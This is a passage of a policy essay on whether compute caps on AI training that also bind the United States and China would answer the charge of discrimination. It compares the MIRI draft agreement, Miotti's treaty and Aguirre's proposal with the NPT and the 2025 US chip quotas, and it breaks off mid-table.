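# Would AI training limits that also bind the United States and China answer the charge of discrimination?

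## The objection, and the proposal to meet it with equal limits

A proposed kind of international agreement would limit AI training by having governments stop developers from putting more than a set amount of computation into any one model. Supporters expect the most heavily trained models to be the most dangerous. Because a handful of states control the supply of the chips that do this computation, they could enforce the limits even against countries that never agreed to them. This invites the discrimination objection, familiar from nuclear diplomacy, that powerful states forbid others what they keep for themselves. One reply is that the United States, China and the other leading developers should accept the same verified limits that they ask of everyone else.

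### Computation and the cap

A modern AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train it, a developer runs text or other data through the model, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the parameters to reduce that error, over trillions of words and word fragments. Engineers count the arithmetic this takes in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each word or fragment, so training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion words and fragments takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts GPT-4 and its contemporaries at around 10²⁵ FLOP.

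Developers have generally made AI models more capable by using more computation to train bigger models on more data. Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), calls computing capacity ("compute") a critical input to developing, training and running AI systems. A compute cap is a legal limit on the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train one model. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the fullest proposal for one so far, a draft agreement that would have the United States and China lead.

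A cap is plausible as law mainly because large training runs need a lot of hardware. That hardware is usually measured in H100-equivalents, named after a chip from the American firm Nvidia that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. In 16-bit arithmetic, the H100's peak rate is about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a developer gets 40 percent of that rate, 50,000 H100s reach 10²⁶ FLOP in roughly two months, while 5,000 need more than a year and a half. An inspector enforcing a cap of that size would therefore mostly be looking for buildings full of chips, unless developers find ways to get the same capability from much less computation.

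Writers on AI governance often compare chips to uranium, but the comparison holds only in part. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw nuclear lessons for AI. Several of them favour controlling chips because, unlike data and algorithms, chips are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain. But chips give off no radiation to detect, and anyone who obtains a finished model's parameters can copy them. A cap may therefore work before and during training, but it does little about a model that already exists.

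### Who controls the chips

Four steps in making an AI chip matter here, and very few firms can do any of them.

American companies design most AI chips. Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives Nvidia about 65.5 percent of the computing capacity that five leading designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025. Google, AMD and Amazon bring the American share to about 97 percent, and the Chinese firm Huawei shipped the rest.

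Nvidia relies on factories called foundries to make its chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, took 72.5 percent of contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9 percent for South Korea's Samsung and 5.4 percent for China's SMIC, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Those figures cover all kinds of chips, so they understate the concentration in the chips that matter for AI. Ereli (2026), in *The Compute Hierarchy*, puts TSMC's share of the most advanced chips above 90 percent, though that figure comes from a 2022 book.

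AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory stacked close beside the processor. Three firms supply that market. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts their shares for the second quarter of 2026 at 50 percent for SK Hynix and 33 percent for Samsung, both South Korean, and 18 percent for the American firm Micron. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

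A supplier state is one whose firms or laws control one of these steps and which others cannot easily replace. The term covers Taiwan, whatever its diplomatic status. The United States has the longest reach because it applies its law to American technology abroad. Shivam Kumar, a law student at the University of Allahabad, explains how this works in Völkerrechtsblog's *Rationed Intelligence* (2026). If a factory in Taiwan uses American design software or machinery to make a chip, Washington claims the right to stop the sale, even if no American company takes part. A foreign firm that ignores the claim risks being put on the Entity List, which cuts it off from American business. Most firms comply because they can't do without that business. A group of supplier states could enforce a compute cap in much the same way, by selling chips only to buyers who accept the cap and its inspections.

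Ownership of the finished chips is concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own over 70 percent of the world's AI compute, and that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and any capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which looked at 500 large machines instead of chip sales, put the shares at about 75 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China. On either count, almost everyone else is far behind. The United States and China would have to lead an agreement on equal caps, and they also have the most training to give up. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* attributes nearly all the estimated computation behind frontier models to these two countries.

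### The nuclear version of the complaint

The 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT) divides its members into nuclear-weapon states, defined as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and all others. Only five countries (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) meet that definition, and the fixed date means no other country ever can. The five promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. All other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all their peaceful nuclear material, which the treaty does not require of the five. Every member keeps a right to peaceful nuclear energy. Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. This pledge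 was meant to make the division temporary, but it has no deadline, and the parties have long argued over whether the five have kept it.

India never joined the NPT. IDSA's *NPT@50*, a brief from a defence institute in New Delhi, recounts that the Indian delegate M. A. Husain used the phrase "atomic apartheid" during the negotiations. He was attacking an American plan to keep the technology of peaceful nuclear explosions and sell the service to everyone else. Thirty years later, after India's nuclear tests of May 1998, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, wrote the best-known statement of the case, *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. Singh (1998) argued that India could scarcely accept a regime that "arbitrarily divided nuclear haves from have-nots", and asked why deterrence would not work for India if it worked for the West.

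By "apartheid," Singh meant the division between countries under some nuclear power's protection, which by Singh's account included most of the northern hemisphere, and the countries of Africa and southern Asia, which have no such protection. This differs slightly from the treaty's division into two classes. Singh therefore proposed either disarmament by everyone or equal security for everyone. India's position has changed little since. At the United Nations in October 2025, its delegation said there was "no question" of joining the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state, according to the Permanent Mission of India to the UN's *India's Explanation of Vote* (2025).

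India had other reasons as well. Internal notes from April 1968, which IDSA draws on, show that officials had already decided against signing and were working out how to present the decision. Husain thought it hard to fault a treaty about the spread of weapons for leaving existing arsenals alone, but advised continuing to make the complaint to "justify our decision not to sign NPT". A committee of senior officials wanted the delegation to vote for stronger disarmament language and then call it insufficient. Weiss (2010), in *India and the NPT*, describes a dual-track strategy of building weapons while criticising the regime as discriminatory. The charge still has a basis, because the treaty does treat its members differently. But this history suggests that a fairer rule could fully answer the argument and still fail to persuade the state that made it to join.

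### The chip quotas of January 2025

Concerns about nuclear weapons have affected India's access to computers before. The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders* describes how the Pentagon opposed the sale of an American supercomputer to India, partly because of India's nuclear weapons programme, before the Commerce Department licensed a mid-powered model. The closest AI counterpart to the NPT's two classes of countries was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the outgoing Biden administration issued in January 2025 and which divided the world into three classes.

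Eighteen allies could buy advanced AI chips without limit, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect refusal. Everyone else went into a middle tier, which put India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland alongside Yemen. According to CSIS, each middle-tier country could import a total of 49,901 H100-equivalents through 2027, apart from small orders. Because the unit measured computing power, the same allowance would buy fewer chips of each new generation, about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s or about 13,000 of the later GB300s. Epoch AI estimates that Google alone holds around 5 million H100-equivalents, a hundred times one country's quota.

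A country could raise its ceiling to 100,000 advanced GPUs by signing an agreement with Washington, as Takshashila Institution's *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000 advanced GPUs?* (2025) explained. An individual company could go higher still if it met American security standards and cut its supply ties with China. CSIS nonetheless interprets the framework's purpose as keeping middle-tier countries at least a generation behind the frontier, which the framework placed at 10²⁶ FLOP. The United States accepted no ceiling on its own chips or training.

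CSIS also considered the defence that hardly any of these countries were going to build frontier models anyway. It replied that telling a country it was never going to win is very different from telling it "you are not allowed to try". ORF America, the Washington affiliate of an Indian think tank, was blunter. It found earlier controls on China understandable but saw in the new ones "an excess of fear and unchecked paranoia". Kumar compared the tiers directly with the NPT. The tiers are worse in one respect, because states negotiated the NPT and chose whether to join it, while Washington assigned the tiers by itself and a country that disliked its place had no international body to appeal to.

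The Trump administration rescinded the framework and its quotas in May 2025 and began negotiating with countries individually. In January 2026 it replaced the presumption of refusal for some chip sales to China with case-by-case review. Takshashila Institution's *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?* (2026), written almost a year after the framework was withdrawn, still objected that access to chips depended on "the policy mood of the US administration", and that countries like India "have no say in it". So at least some of the objectors wanted something other than a bigger quota.

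### Three things "discriminatory" can mean

People who call a regime discriminatory may be making any of three complaints, and a reform can resolve one without affecting the others.

The complaint may be about unequal duties. Parties have equal duties when the same rule binds all of them from the same date. The NPT fails this test because it forbids most of its members to build nuclear weapons and lets five keep theirs.

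The charge of discrimination may be about a rule's effect. A rule has equal effect when it leaves the parties in comparable positions, given what each already has. A training cap of 10²⁶ FLOP that took effect everywhere at the same time could fail to do this, because companies that had already trained models above the cap would keep them, while a country starting later could never train one.

The charge of discrimination may instead be that states have unequal say in changing, applying and enforcing the rule. The NPT's members have unequal say because no amendment can pass without the vote of every nuclear-weapon state.

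The quotas of January 2025 failed on all three counts, but the objectors differ over which failure matters most. Singh would have accepted either equal duties (everyone disarms) or a kind of equal effect (everyone is secure). Kumar mainly wants the affected states to have a say, through publicly stated criteria, a part in setting them, and some procedure for review. A compute cap that binds the United States and China from its first day, with no exemptions, provides equal duties by definition. It would meet much of Singh's complaint but might do very little for Kumar's.

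### Four views of equal caps

There are four positions on equal caps. Some argue that they remove the objection, because the complaint was always about the double standard, and a rule that also binds the states that wrote it has none. Critics reply that equal caps would preserve a hierarchy, because the leading states would keep their chips, the models they have already trained and their control over supply. Others think the argument is pointless, because supplier states will never accept limits on themselves while they are ahead, and nobody can force them to. A fourth view is that an unequal regime can be legitimate if the states it restricts gain enough from it, in security or shared benefits, to have good reason to consent.

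## The view that equal limits remove the objection

On this view, a compute cap does not need the NPT's separate sets of duties for the five nuclear-weapon states and for everyone else. If a single rule forbade everyone to train a model above some size, and bound the United States and China from its first day, neither country would be telling others to give up something it still does. Singh's question of why deterrence should work for the West and not for India would have no equivalent, because the West would have accepted the same limit.

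Timing also helps the argument. When the NPT was signed in 1968, five countries already had nuclear weapons, so a treaty with one rule for everybody would have meant disarming them. The main reason for proposing a cap on AI training is to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every intellectual task. Nobody has built it yet, so a treaty doesn't need a class of states that may keep it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draw the same contrast in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft agreement. They write that the NPT is meant to contain a threat that already exists, while they want to "prevent a threat from existing at all". They point to an international protocol on blinding lasers, which forbids all its parties to use or transfer lasers designed to cause permanent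 blindness and creates no privileged class.

Equal limits seem to remove the objection where superintelligence is concerned. But a cap has to forbid much more than superintelligence, because nobody can tell beforehand which training run would produce it. Whether the cap treats countries alike therefore depends on where it is set and how it applies to models that already exceed it.

### What the MIRI draft requires

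Article I commits every party not to develop or deploy superintelligence, and to stop anyone in its territory from doing so. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors can't measure that capability, so the working limits apply to things they can count. Any unauthorised development beyond those limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

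The main limits are in Article IV, which bars parties from carrying out or permitting any training run of more than 10²⁴ FLOP. A lower limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, the further training that improves a finished model at, for example, reasoning or following instructions. The draft counts any training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, so the owners of older models could make only modest adjustments to them. The Chinese company DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by post-training an earlier model, V3. The draft's rounded figures, about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1 and 3 × 10²⁴ for V3, suggest that this post-training used several times the 10²³ limit.

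Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need permission. Before a run starts, the government concerned reports it with an estimate of the total FLOP and gives inspectors supervised access to all the training code and data. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list. Inspectors representing the United States and inspectors representing China must all be present at the site and approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse. Anyone may train below 10²² FLOP without reporting it.

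The best evidence for this view is that the draft would give inspectors from a rival power a veto over training in the United States and China. An American company that wanted to train a mid-sized model in Virginia would need a Chinese official's signature as well as an American one, whereas the NPT does not require the five recognized nuclear-weapon states to admit inspectors at all. A company in Brazil would need the same two signatures, both from foreign officials. Brazil could object that it has less say than the United States and China, which also make up the draft's initial governing council, but the duty would be the same in Brazil as in Virginia.

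Under Article V, each party has 120 days from the agreement taking effect to find every cluster of AI chips above 16 H100-equivalents in its territory and bring it into a declared facility that inspectors can reach. Each party must also submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities, connections and any serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Chips count as one cluster if they sit together or are joined by fast links, which makes it harder to avoid the rule by spreading them over several rooms. Owners keep their chips, and large data centres can stay where they are, but inspectors check what the chips do.

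The draft also restricts research that would make training much more efficient. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold each year, so a cap on FLOP alone would become less effective over time. The draft makes exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, which could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision. On paper, every party can use these exceptions on the same terms.

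### Why sixteen chips

An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second at its peak. The draft assumes that a developer gets half of that, so sixteen chips, the largest permitted undeclared cluster, do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that rate they would reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, in about 7.3 days, and 10²⁴ FLOP, the forbidden level, in two years. These assumptions favour the cheat. With 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent of peak, the same chips would need 18 days to reach the first level and five years to reach the second.

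| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | When the draft expects authorities to have found clusters above this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | under 3 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | year 2 |

The last column conflicts with Article V, which requires governments to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days, but an appendix to the draft allows up to two years for the smallest clusters. A hidden cluster of 90 chips could finish a 10²⁴ run in about 130 days. That would be a breach, though probably not a very dangerous one, because the run would take less than a tenth of the computation used to train GPT-4.

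The chip limit also covers smaller installations as chips improve. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. By CSIS's conversion, one Nvidia B200 is worth about 2.3 H100s, so a single server with eight of them exceeds the limit. Universities and mid-sized companies in many countries would have to declare their hardware, although most of the world's AI chips belong to American firms.

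### The models already above the cap

Scher and colleagues described 10²⁴ FLOP as slightly below what developers had used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. Besides DeepSeek's models, they mentioned gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model trained with about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They estimated that 50 to 100 existing models exceeded the cap.

Many of those models are far above it. Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models of at least 10²⁵ FLOP. They include Doubao-pro, from the Chinese company ByteDance, at about 2.5 × 10²⁵, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶, a figure that Epoch AI labels speculative. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model above 10²⁶. It projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 depending on assumptions about investment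 and the number of developers.

Grok 4 has the largest training run that Epoch AI has estimated, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 times the cap. xAI released it in July 2025, so "slightly below" was a fair description only of models trained with less compute that summer, not of the largest ones.

The gap between the MIRI cap and the largest training runs has widened in 2026. Epoch AI finds that the computation used for frontier models grows about fivefold a year, which would put the largest runs of 2026 above 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Informal estimates are lower, at a little over 10²⁷, and developers rarely publish their figures. By either estimate, the cap is now at most a thousandth the size of the largest runs.

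A thousandfold lead in computation is hard to make up, even though it doesn't make a model a thousand times better. If training kept getting three times more efficient each year, a country starting at the cap would need more than six years to match what 10²⁷ FLOP can produce today, and the draft's research restrictions are meant to stop that kind of progress.

### A harsher treaty and a higher cap

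Two years before the MIRI draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed the same ceiling with a much harsher rule about existing models. Under the treaty, which Miotti drafted with a co-author, each party prohibits the "civilian or military development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, and lighter regulation starts at 10²¹ FLOP. GPT-4 was already on sale and had taken more than ten times the ceiling to train, so the United States would have had to withdraw the best-known AI model in the world.

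Miotti's Article IX closely follows Article VI of the NPT. In it, the parties promise to negotiate in good faith on "effective measures relating to the cessation of an artificial intelligence arms race". In the NPT, the five nuclear-weapon states make only this kind of promise about reducing their own arsenals. Miotti's treaty adds the promise to a ban that already binds every party, so the limits would remain even if the negotiations produced nothing.

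The inspection clauses resemble Article VI in a more worrying way. Parties to Miotti's treaty must report their large concentrations of chips, but they only promise to negotiate in good faith about creating an agency to verify compliance and admitting independent evaluators. Neither promise has a deadline. The ban would bind the leading states immediately, but other states might wait years for proof that the leading states were complying.

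The treaty would enter into force 60 days after a second state ratified it, and neither state would have to be the United States or China. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper from the same autumn, proposed a more definite sequence. It called for the United States and Britain to adopt national caps at once and for most of the major AI powers to sign a treaty within twelve months of the UK AI Safety Summit of November 2023, but this did not happen.

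*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) sets the cap much higher, at 10²⁷ FLOP. It also limits running a model to 10²⁰ operations a second, about what 100,000 H100s can do. Aguirre counts computation more strictly, so if a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, the larger model's training counts towards the total.

Aguirre's training limit was higher than any model had reached by March 2025. If governments had adopted it then, no country would have had a model that others were no longer allowed to build, and "nobody has it yet" would have been true. Given the estimates for 2026, that may no longer be the case.

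Aguirre accepts a drawback of setting the cap high. A compute limit is a blunt tool, and unless it is quite low, it probably won't prevent AI powerful enough to disrupt society. Aguirre leaves that danger mainly to liability law and licensing. A lower cap would be safer but less fair, because it would increase the number of existing models that latecomers are not allowed to match.

Under Aguirre's plan, the United States would move first. Its government would ask companies, including foreign ones that do business in America or use American-made chips, to stop any training run that might exceed the limit. It could lift the pause if other countries refused to take similar steps. The United States, China and other countries with advanced chip factories would then negotiate an agreement and set up an agency modelled on the IAEA. The remaining countries could join afterwards.

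| | MIRI draft | Miotti | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training ceiling | 10²⁴ FLOP; 10²³ for post-training | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Lighter duties begin at | 10²² FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Existing models above the ceiling | stay in use | parties ban possession and use | none in March 2025 |
| First to come under the limits | United States and China | the first two states to ratify | companies within American reach |
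| Starting date | when the agreement takes effect; chip registers within 120 days | 60 days after the second ratification | when Washington announces a pause; a treaty follows |

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) also suggest building tamper-proof FLOP caps into the chips themselves, among other controls. Such chips could apply the same ceiling to an American laboratory as to anyone else. They acknowledge that some of these mechanisms, particularly the hardware changes, aren't ready for use.

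### Why other countries would join

Scher and colleagues rely first on governments' fear. They expect governments to sign once they understand that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, and they think even a 10 percent chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade them. A government that believed this would have good reason to join even if the terms were not perfectly equal. It would care much more that the United States and China had stopped than that their older models were bigger than its own.

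The other main reason is access to chips. Under the draft, only parties may own or operate AI chips and chip factories that could contribute to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. Sales of AI chips between parties are approved by default, and sales to outsiders are refused by default. Scher and colleagues compare this with the IAEA's role, in which countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections in exchange for access to nuclear materials for peaceful use. They also mention security benefits and shared AI infrastructure, with sanctions for states that still refuse to join. Miotti's treaty includes a promise of cooperation to spread the benefits of safe AI around the world, but no plan for doing so.

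These reasons persuade different governments. The discrimination objection is most likely to come from a government that doubts the danger, or suspects the leading states of exaggerating it. Fear won't persuade that government to join, but access to chips might. However, Washington's quotas of January 2025 also withheld chips from countries that declined the terms, and Aguirre would use export controls against non-members in the same way. Equal caps matter because they change what the leading states give up, and a reluctant government could at least tell its public that the Americans and Chinese had accepted the same ceiling, but the caps don't change the pressure on that government to join.

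### Whether nobody has it yet

The claim that nobody has what the agreement forbids is true of superintelligence as the MIRI draft defines it, but not of models that fall between the draft's cap and superintelligence. Dozens of models already exceed the cap, and companies in two countries trained nearly all of the largest ones. Unlike the NPT, the MIRI draft has no cut-off date for countries, but it does have one for models. Models trained before the agreement takes effect may stay in use, but nobody may train another of that size outside the supervised exceptions.

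Scher and colleagues would leave these models in use partly because developers have published the parameters of many of them, so governments couldn't stop people from running them. Publication helps the case for equality, since a university in Nairobi can download DeepSeek-R1 as easily as one in Boston can. But closed models run on servers that their owners control, and governments could order the owners to switch them off. The draft keeps closed models because Scher and colleagues want people to go on benefiting from AI that they consider safe.

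A defender of equal caps can reply that an old model isn't a weapon, and that the leading states would still give up a great deal. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead as a drawback of their plan. They also cite two arms treaties as precedents for numerical limits. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, which hindered the development of bigger warheads but let both countries keep the warheads they already had.

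The MIRI draft is much closer to the second. Its parties would stop building larger models but keep the ones they have. This may not satisfy the NPT's critics. India, one of those critics, has never signed the 1996 treaty against nuclear test explosions, which bans the same tests for every country but doesn't restrict existing arsenals.

How much the older models matter depends on what they can do when the agreement starts. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable of contributing much to the creation of superintelligence, so it was reasonable to let people keep running them. Models have become much more capable since then. Adoption would also take time. The suggested path has six stages, beginning with joint declarations and voluntary transparency, and the ban on large training runs takes effect only in the fourth. Developers could keep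 training bigger models until then, and any they finished would be exempt.

Scher and colleagues warn that if someone has already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe, governments will have to control its use as well as new training. The owners of such a model would be in much the same position as the five nuclear powers in 1968. An equal cap on new training would then not be enough to answer the charge of discrimination. The owners would also have to give up the model, as Miotti's treaty would require.

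## The view that equal limits leave the hierarchy in place

Most countries have no company that could train a model with 10²⁴ FLOP this year, so a ban on training larger models would not affect them immediately. It would prevent them from building one later, while other countries kept using the large models they already have. A Brazilian critic can accept that American and Brazilian companies face the same limit and still object that it keeps the American companies ahead. The critic can also object that the American government helps decide where the limit is set next, while the Brazilian government has no such role.

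The two complaints are connected. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) describes how the countries that attract most AI investment also gain the most power over how the world governs AI, and how each advantage strengthens the other. If that is right, a rule that leaves the leading countries with both advantages won't reduce those advantages over time, even if it formally treats every country the same.

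### A latecomer's arithmetic

Suppose a company finishes training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP shortly before the agreement takes effect. It is allowed to keep running the model and selling access to it. A month later, another country opens its first serious AI laboratory, which can train models with at most 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the computation used for the company's model.

How long this gap lasts depends on how fast algorithms improve. The MIRI draft assumes that they become three times as efficient each year, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP made t years from now would be worth 10²⁴ × 3ᵗ FLOP at today's efficiency. The latecomer catches up when 3ᵗ = 100, so t = ln 100 / ln 3, or about 4.2 years. The leading company can't use the better algorithms to extend its lead, because the cap also applies to its new runs.

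On these terms, the cap is fairly good for the latecomer. Without an agreement, the largest training runs, which have been growing about fivefold a year, would probably keep growing, and the latecomer would fall further behind unless its own spending grew as fast. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a cap like MIRI's and notes that it would not by itself pause AI development, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models that developers can still train.

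But the MIRI draft also restricts the research that would close the gap. Article VIII covers improvements to training methods that would significantly raise the capabilities of general-purpose AI or dramatically cut the computation it needs. If the restriction works perfectly, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP will produce no better a model in ten years than it does today, and the latecomer will never catch up. If efficiency still improves by 50% each year, instead of tripling, catching up will take about 11 years.

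Lowering the cap would have the same effect even if research continued. The draft lets officials change its thresholds, and Miotti's treaty states that thresholds will need to fall as algorithms improve. If the cap falls by two-thirds each year while efficiency triples, the best model anyone may train stays at the same level indefinitely, and the older model stays a hundredfold above it.

The unequal effect follows from the cap's purpose. Supporters want a cap to stop new models from becoming more capable, and a cap that stops them below the level of the best existing models also stops latecomers from matching those models. Negotiators could keep the cap unchanged until new models equalled the best old ones before lowering it. That would give latecomers parity in about four years, but it would also allow four more years of research on efficient training. Scher and colleagues fear that such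 research would eventually make ordinary consumer computers dangerous.

The 4.2 years is a rough figure. Progress comes in jumps, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. Another discovery of that size would reduce the hundredfold gap to about fourteenfold. The old model can also improve, because its owner may still post-train it a little and because new prompting methods, which the draft does not count as training, can sometimes make a model perform much better. The latecomer could use the same prompting methods, but on a weaker model.

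Finke provides some evidence that keeping a lead can be a deliberate aim. In Finke's scenario, NATO members and China have signed the agreement, and a country outside it has obtained enough chips for a training run at the limit. Finke recommends requiring only four months' notice to withdraw, about as long as the fastest construction of a large data centre so far, so that the signatories can "stay ahead of the non-signatory". This precaution is easier to defend than holding back a fellow member, because it is aimed at a country that has accepted no limits. Still, it would show a government deciding whether to join that the leading countries expect to keep their lead.

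### Open models and rented chips

A defender of equal caps can reply that the latecomer doesn't have to train anything, because it can download an open model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B was trained with five times the compute the cap allows. A latecomer that started from it would be behind the 10²⁶ model by a factor of 20, and with threefold yearly gains it would catch up in about 2.7 years instead of 4.2. Once it has the files, it no longer depends on the goodwill of the company or country that released them.

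The latecomer can't build much on such a model, though, because the draft limits post-training to about 2 percent of the computation that OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120B. A country could adapt the model to its own languages or laws, but it couldn't make it much more capable. There would also be no new large open models, except any that owners later chose to publish from those they had already trained. If the owner of the 10²⁶ model keeps it closed, the research restrictions preserve the gap equally well whether it is twentyfold or hundredfold.

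The other part of the reply is shared access. A hospital in Nairobi can benefit from a good model whether or not Kenya trained it. If people everywhere could use the best existing models on the same terms, most of the practical inequality would disappear. This is probably the best answer to the complaint about effect, but the draft does little to guarantee such access. Under Article XIII, parties gain no access to models they did not train unless the owner grants it. The appendix on stages mentions shared research infrastructure and pooled resources, which would let countries benefit from AI without programmes of their own, but no article requires anyone to provide them.

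Many countries already depend on this kind of access. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing taxes on the use of AI, uses the terms "Compute North" for the few countries that hold the advanced chips and "Compute South" for those that must rent them. *LLM Harms* (2025), a survey of the problems that language models cause, reports that Africa controls less than 1 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and that researchers there rely on occasional educational grants of computing time. Some of the critics it cites call this digital colonialism, because training data flows to the north, which rents computing power back to the south at high prices.

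This dependence already exists, and most of these countries are far from building a frontier model of their own, but a cap would make the dependence a matter of law. A country unhappy with its supplier would lose even the theoretical option of building a comparable model itself. The suppliers' terms can also change quickly, as they did with Washington's short-lived chip quotas. Under the MIRI draft, countries that stayed outside could still rent chips remotely, but Scher and colleagues note that the coalition could stop this too, along with access to AI models over the internet. A guaranteed right of access for members, with someone other than the supplier judging disputes, would deal with much of this, but the suppliers would have to give up some control, which leads to the complaint about who has a say.

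### A council of two

Article III of the MIRI draft puts the agreement under an Executive Council that begins with two members, the United States and China. The council sets overall policy, adopts the budget, approves challenge inspections and appoints the head of the Coalition Technical Body, which does the daily work. Both members must agree before the council can do anything, and either can veto a decision by the technical body. The council may invite other countries of its choice to join its debates and see sensitive information, but they get no vote.

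Scher and colleagues say that this council "emulates" the IAEA's board of governors, but the resemblance is slight. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a set of case studies of security agreements, explains that the IAEA board has 35 members. Thirteen have seats because of their advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's general conference elects the other 22 for two-year terms. States without advanced nuclear programmes can therefore hold a majority on the board. They would have no seat on MIRI's council until the United States and China agreed to give them one.

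The council members have power over individual laboratories because American and Chinese inspectors must both approve any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft doesn't list grounds for refusal or set a deadline for an answer. A company that thinks a refusal is unfair could ask its government to raise a dispute, which the Executive Council would help settle.

The technical body must also pass everything it receives or produces to the United States and China, without filtering. A Brazilian company would in effect report its methods to the governments of the two countries where its largest competitors are based, and Brazil would have no matching right to learn about those competitors' methods. The draft includes protections that make theft harder, such as a ban on inspectors taking data away from the site, but they don't make the sharing mutual.

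Since both inspectors must agree, a dispute between Washington and Beijing over an unrelated issue could also hold up training in a third country. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which governments coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use technology, offers some precedent. It also works by consensus, and Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia used this rule to block updates to the control lists.

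The rule on chipmaking equipment probably matters more in the long run. Article VI approves sales of AI chips by default, but requires the Executive Council's consensus for each transfer of a machine that makes them. The Council has to consider whether the buyer might divert the equipment or leave the agreement. Scher and colleagues explain that chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, while a factory can keep producing them for many more. They particularly fear that a country will join, build up a chip industry and then withdraw.

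That is a reasonable fear. The rule also applies to the two council members, so a sale of equipment within the United States would need China's agreement. But the United States and China already have chip industries, and a country without one could start only with the consent of both. The council may also limit the world's total production of AI chips, and Article VIII restricts research on better chips and better ways of making them. A country that depends on supplier states when it joins is therefore likely to remain dependent on them. The NPT at least affirms every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy, but the MIRI draft includes no similar right to make chips.

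The draft's amendment rules are also more unequal than the NPT's. Each nuclear-weapon state can block an amendment to the NPT, but even together they can't pass one without the votes of a majority of all the parties. Under Article XIV of the MIRI draft, an amendment takes effect once the Executive Council agrees on it. Other members may send recommendations, which the council "is not obligated to adopt", and may attend a review conference every three years. The United States and China could therefore sign an agreement with Brazil and later rewrite Brazil's obligations without its vote. Brazil could withdraw with a year's notice, but during that year it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

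### The version that gave other countries a vote

An earlier version of the MIRI draft spread power much more widely. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence. It had the same training limits and sixteen-chip rule as the MIRI draft but very different institutions, including a central agency called the International Superintelligence Agency.

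| | Earlier draft | MIRI draft |
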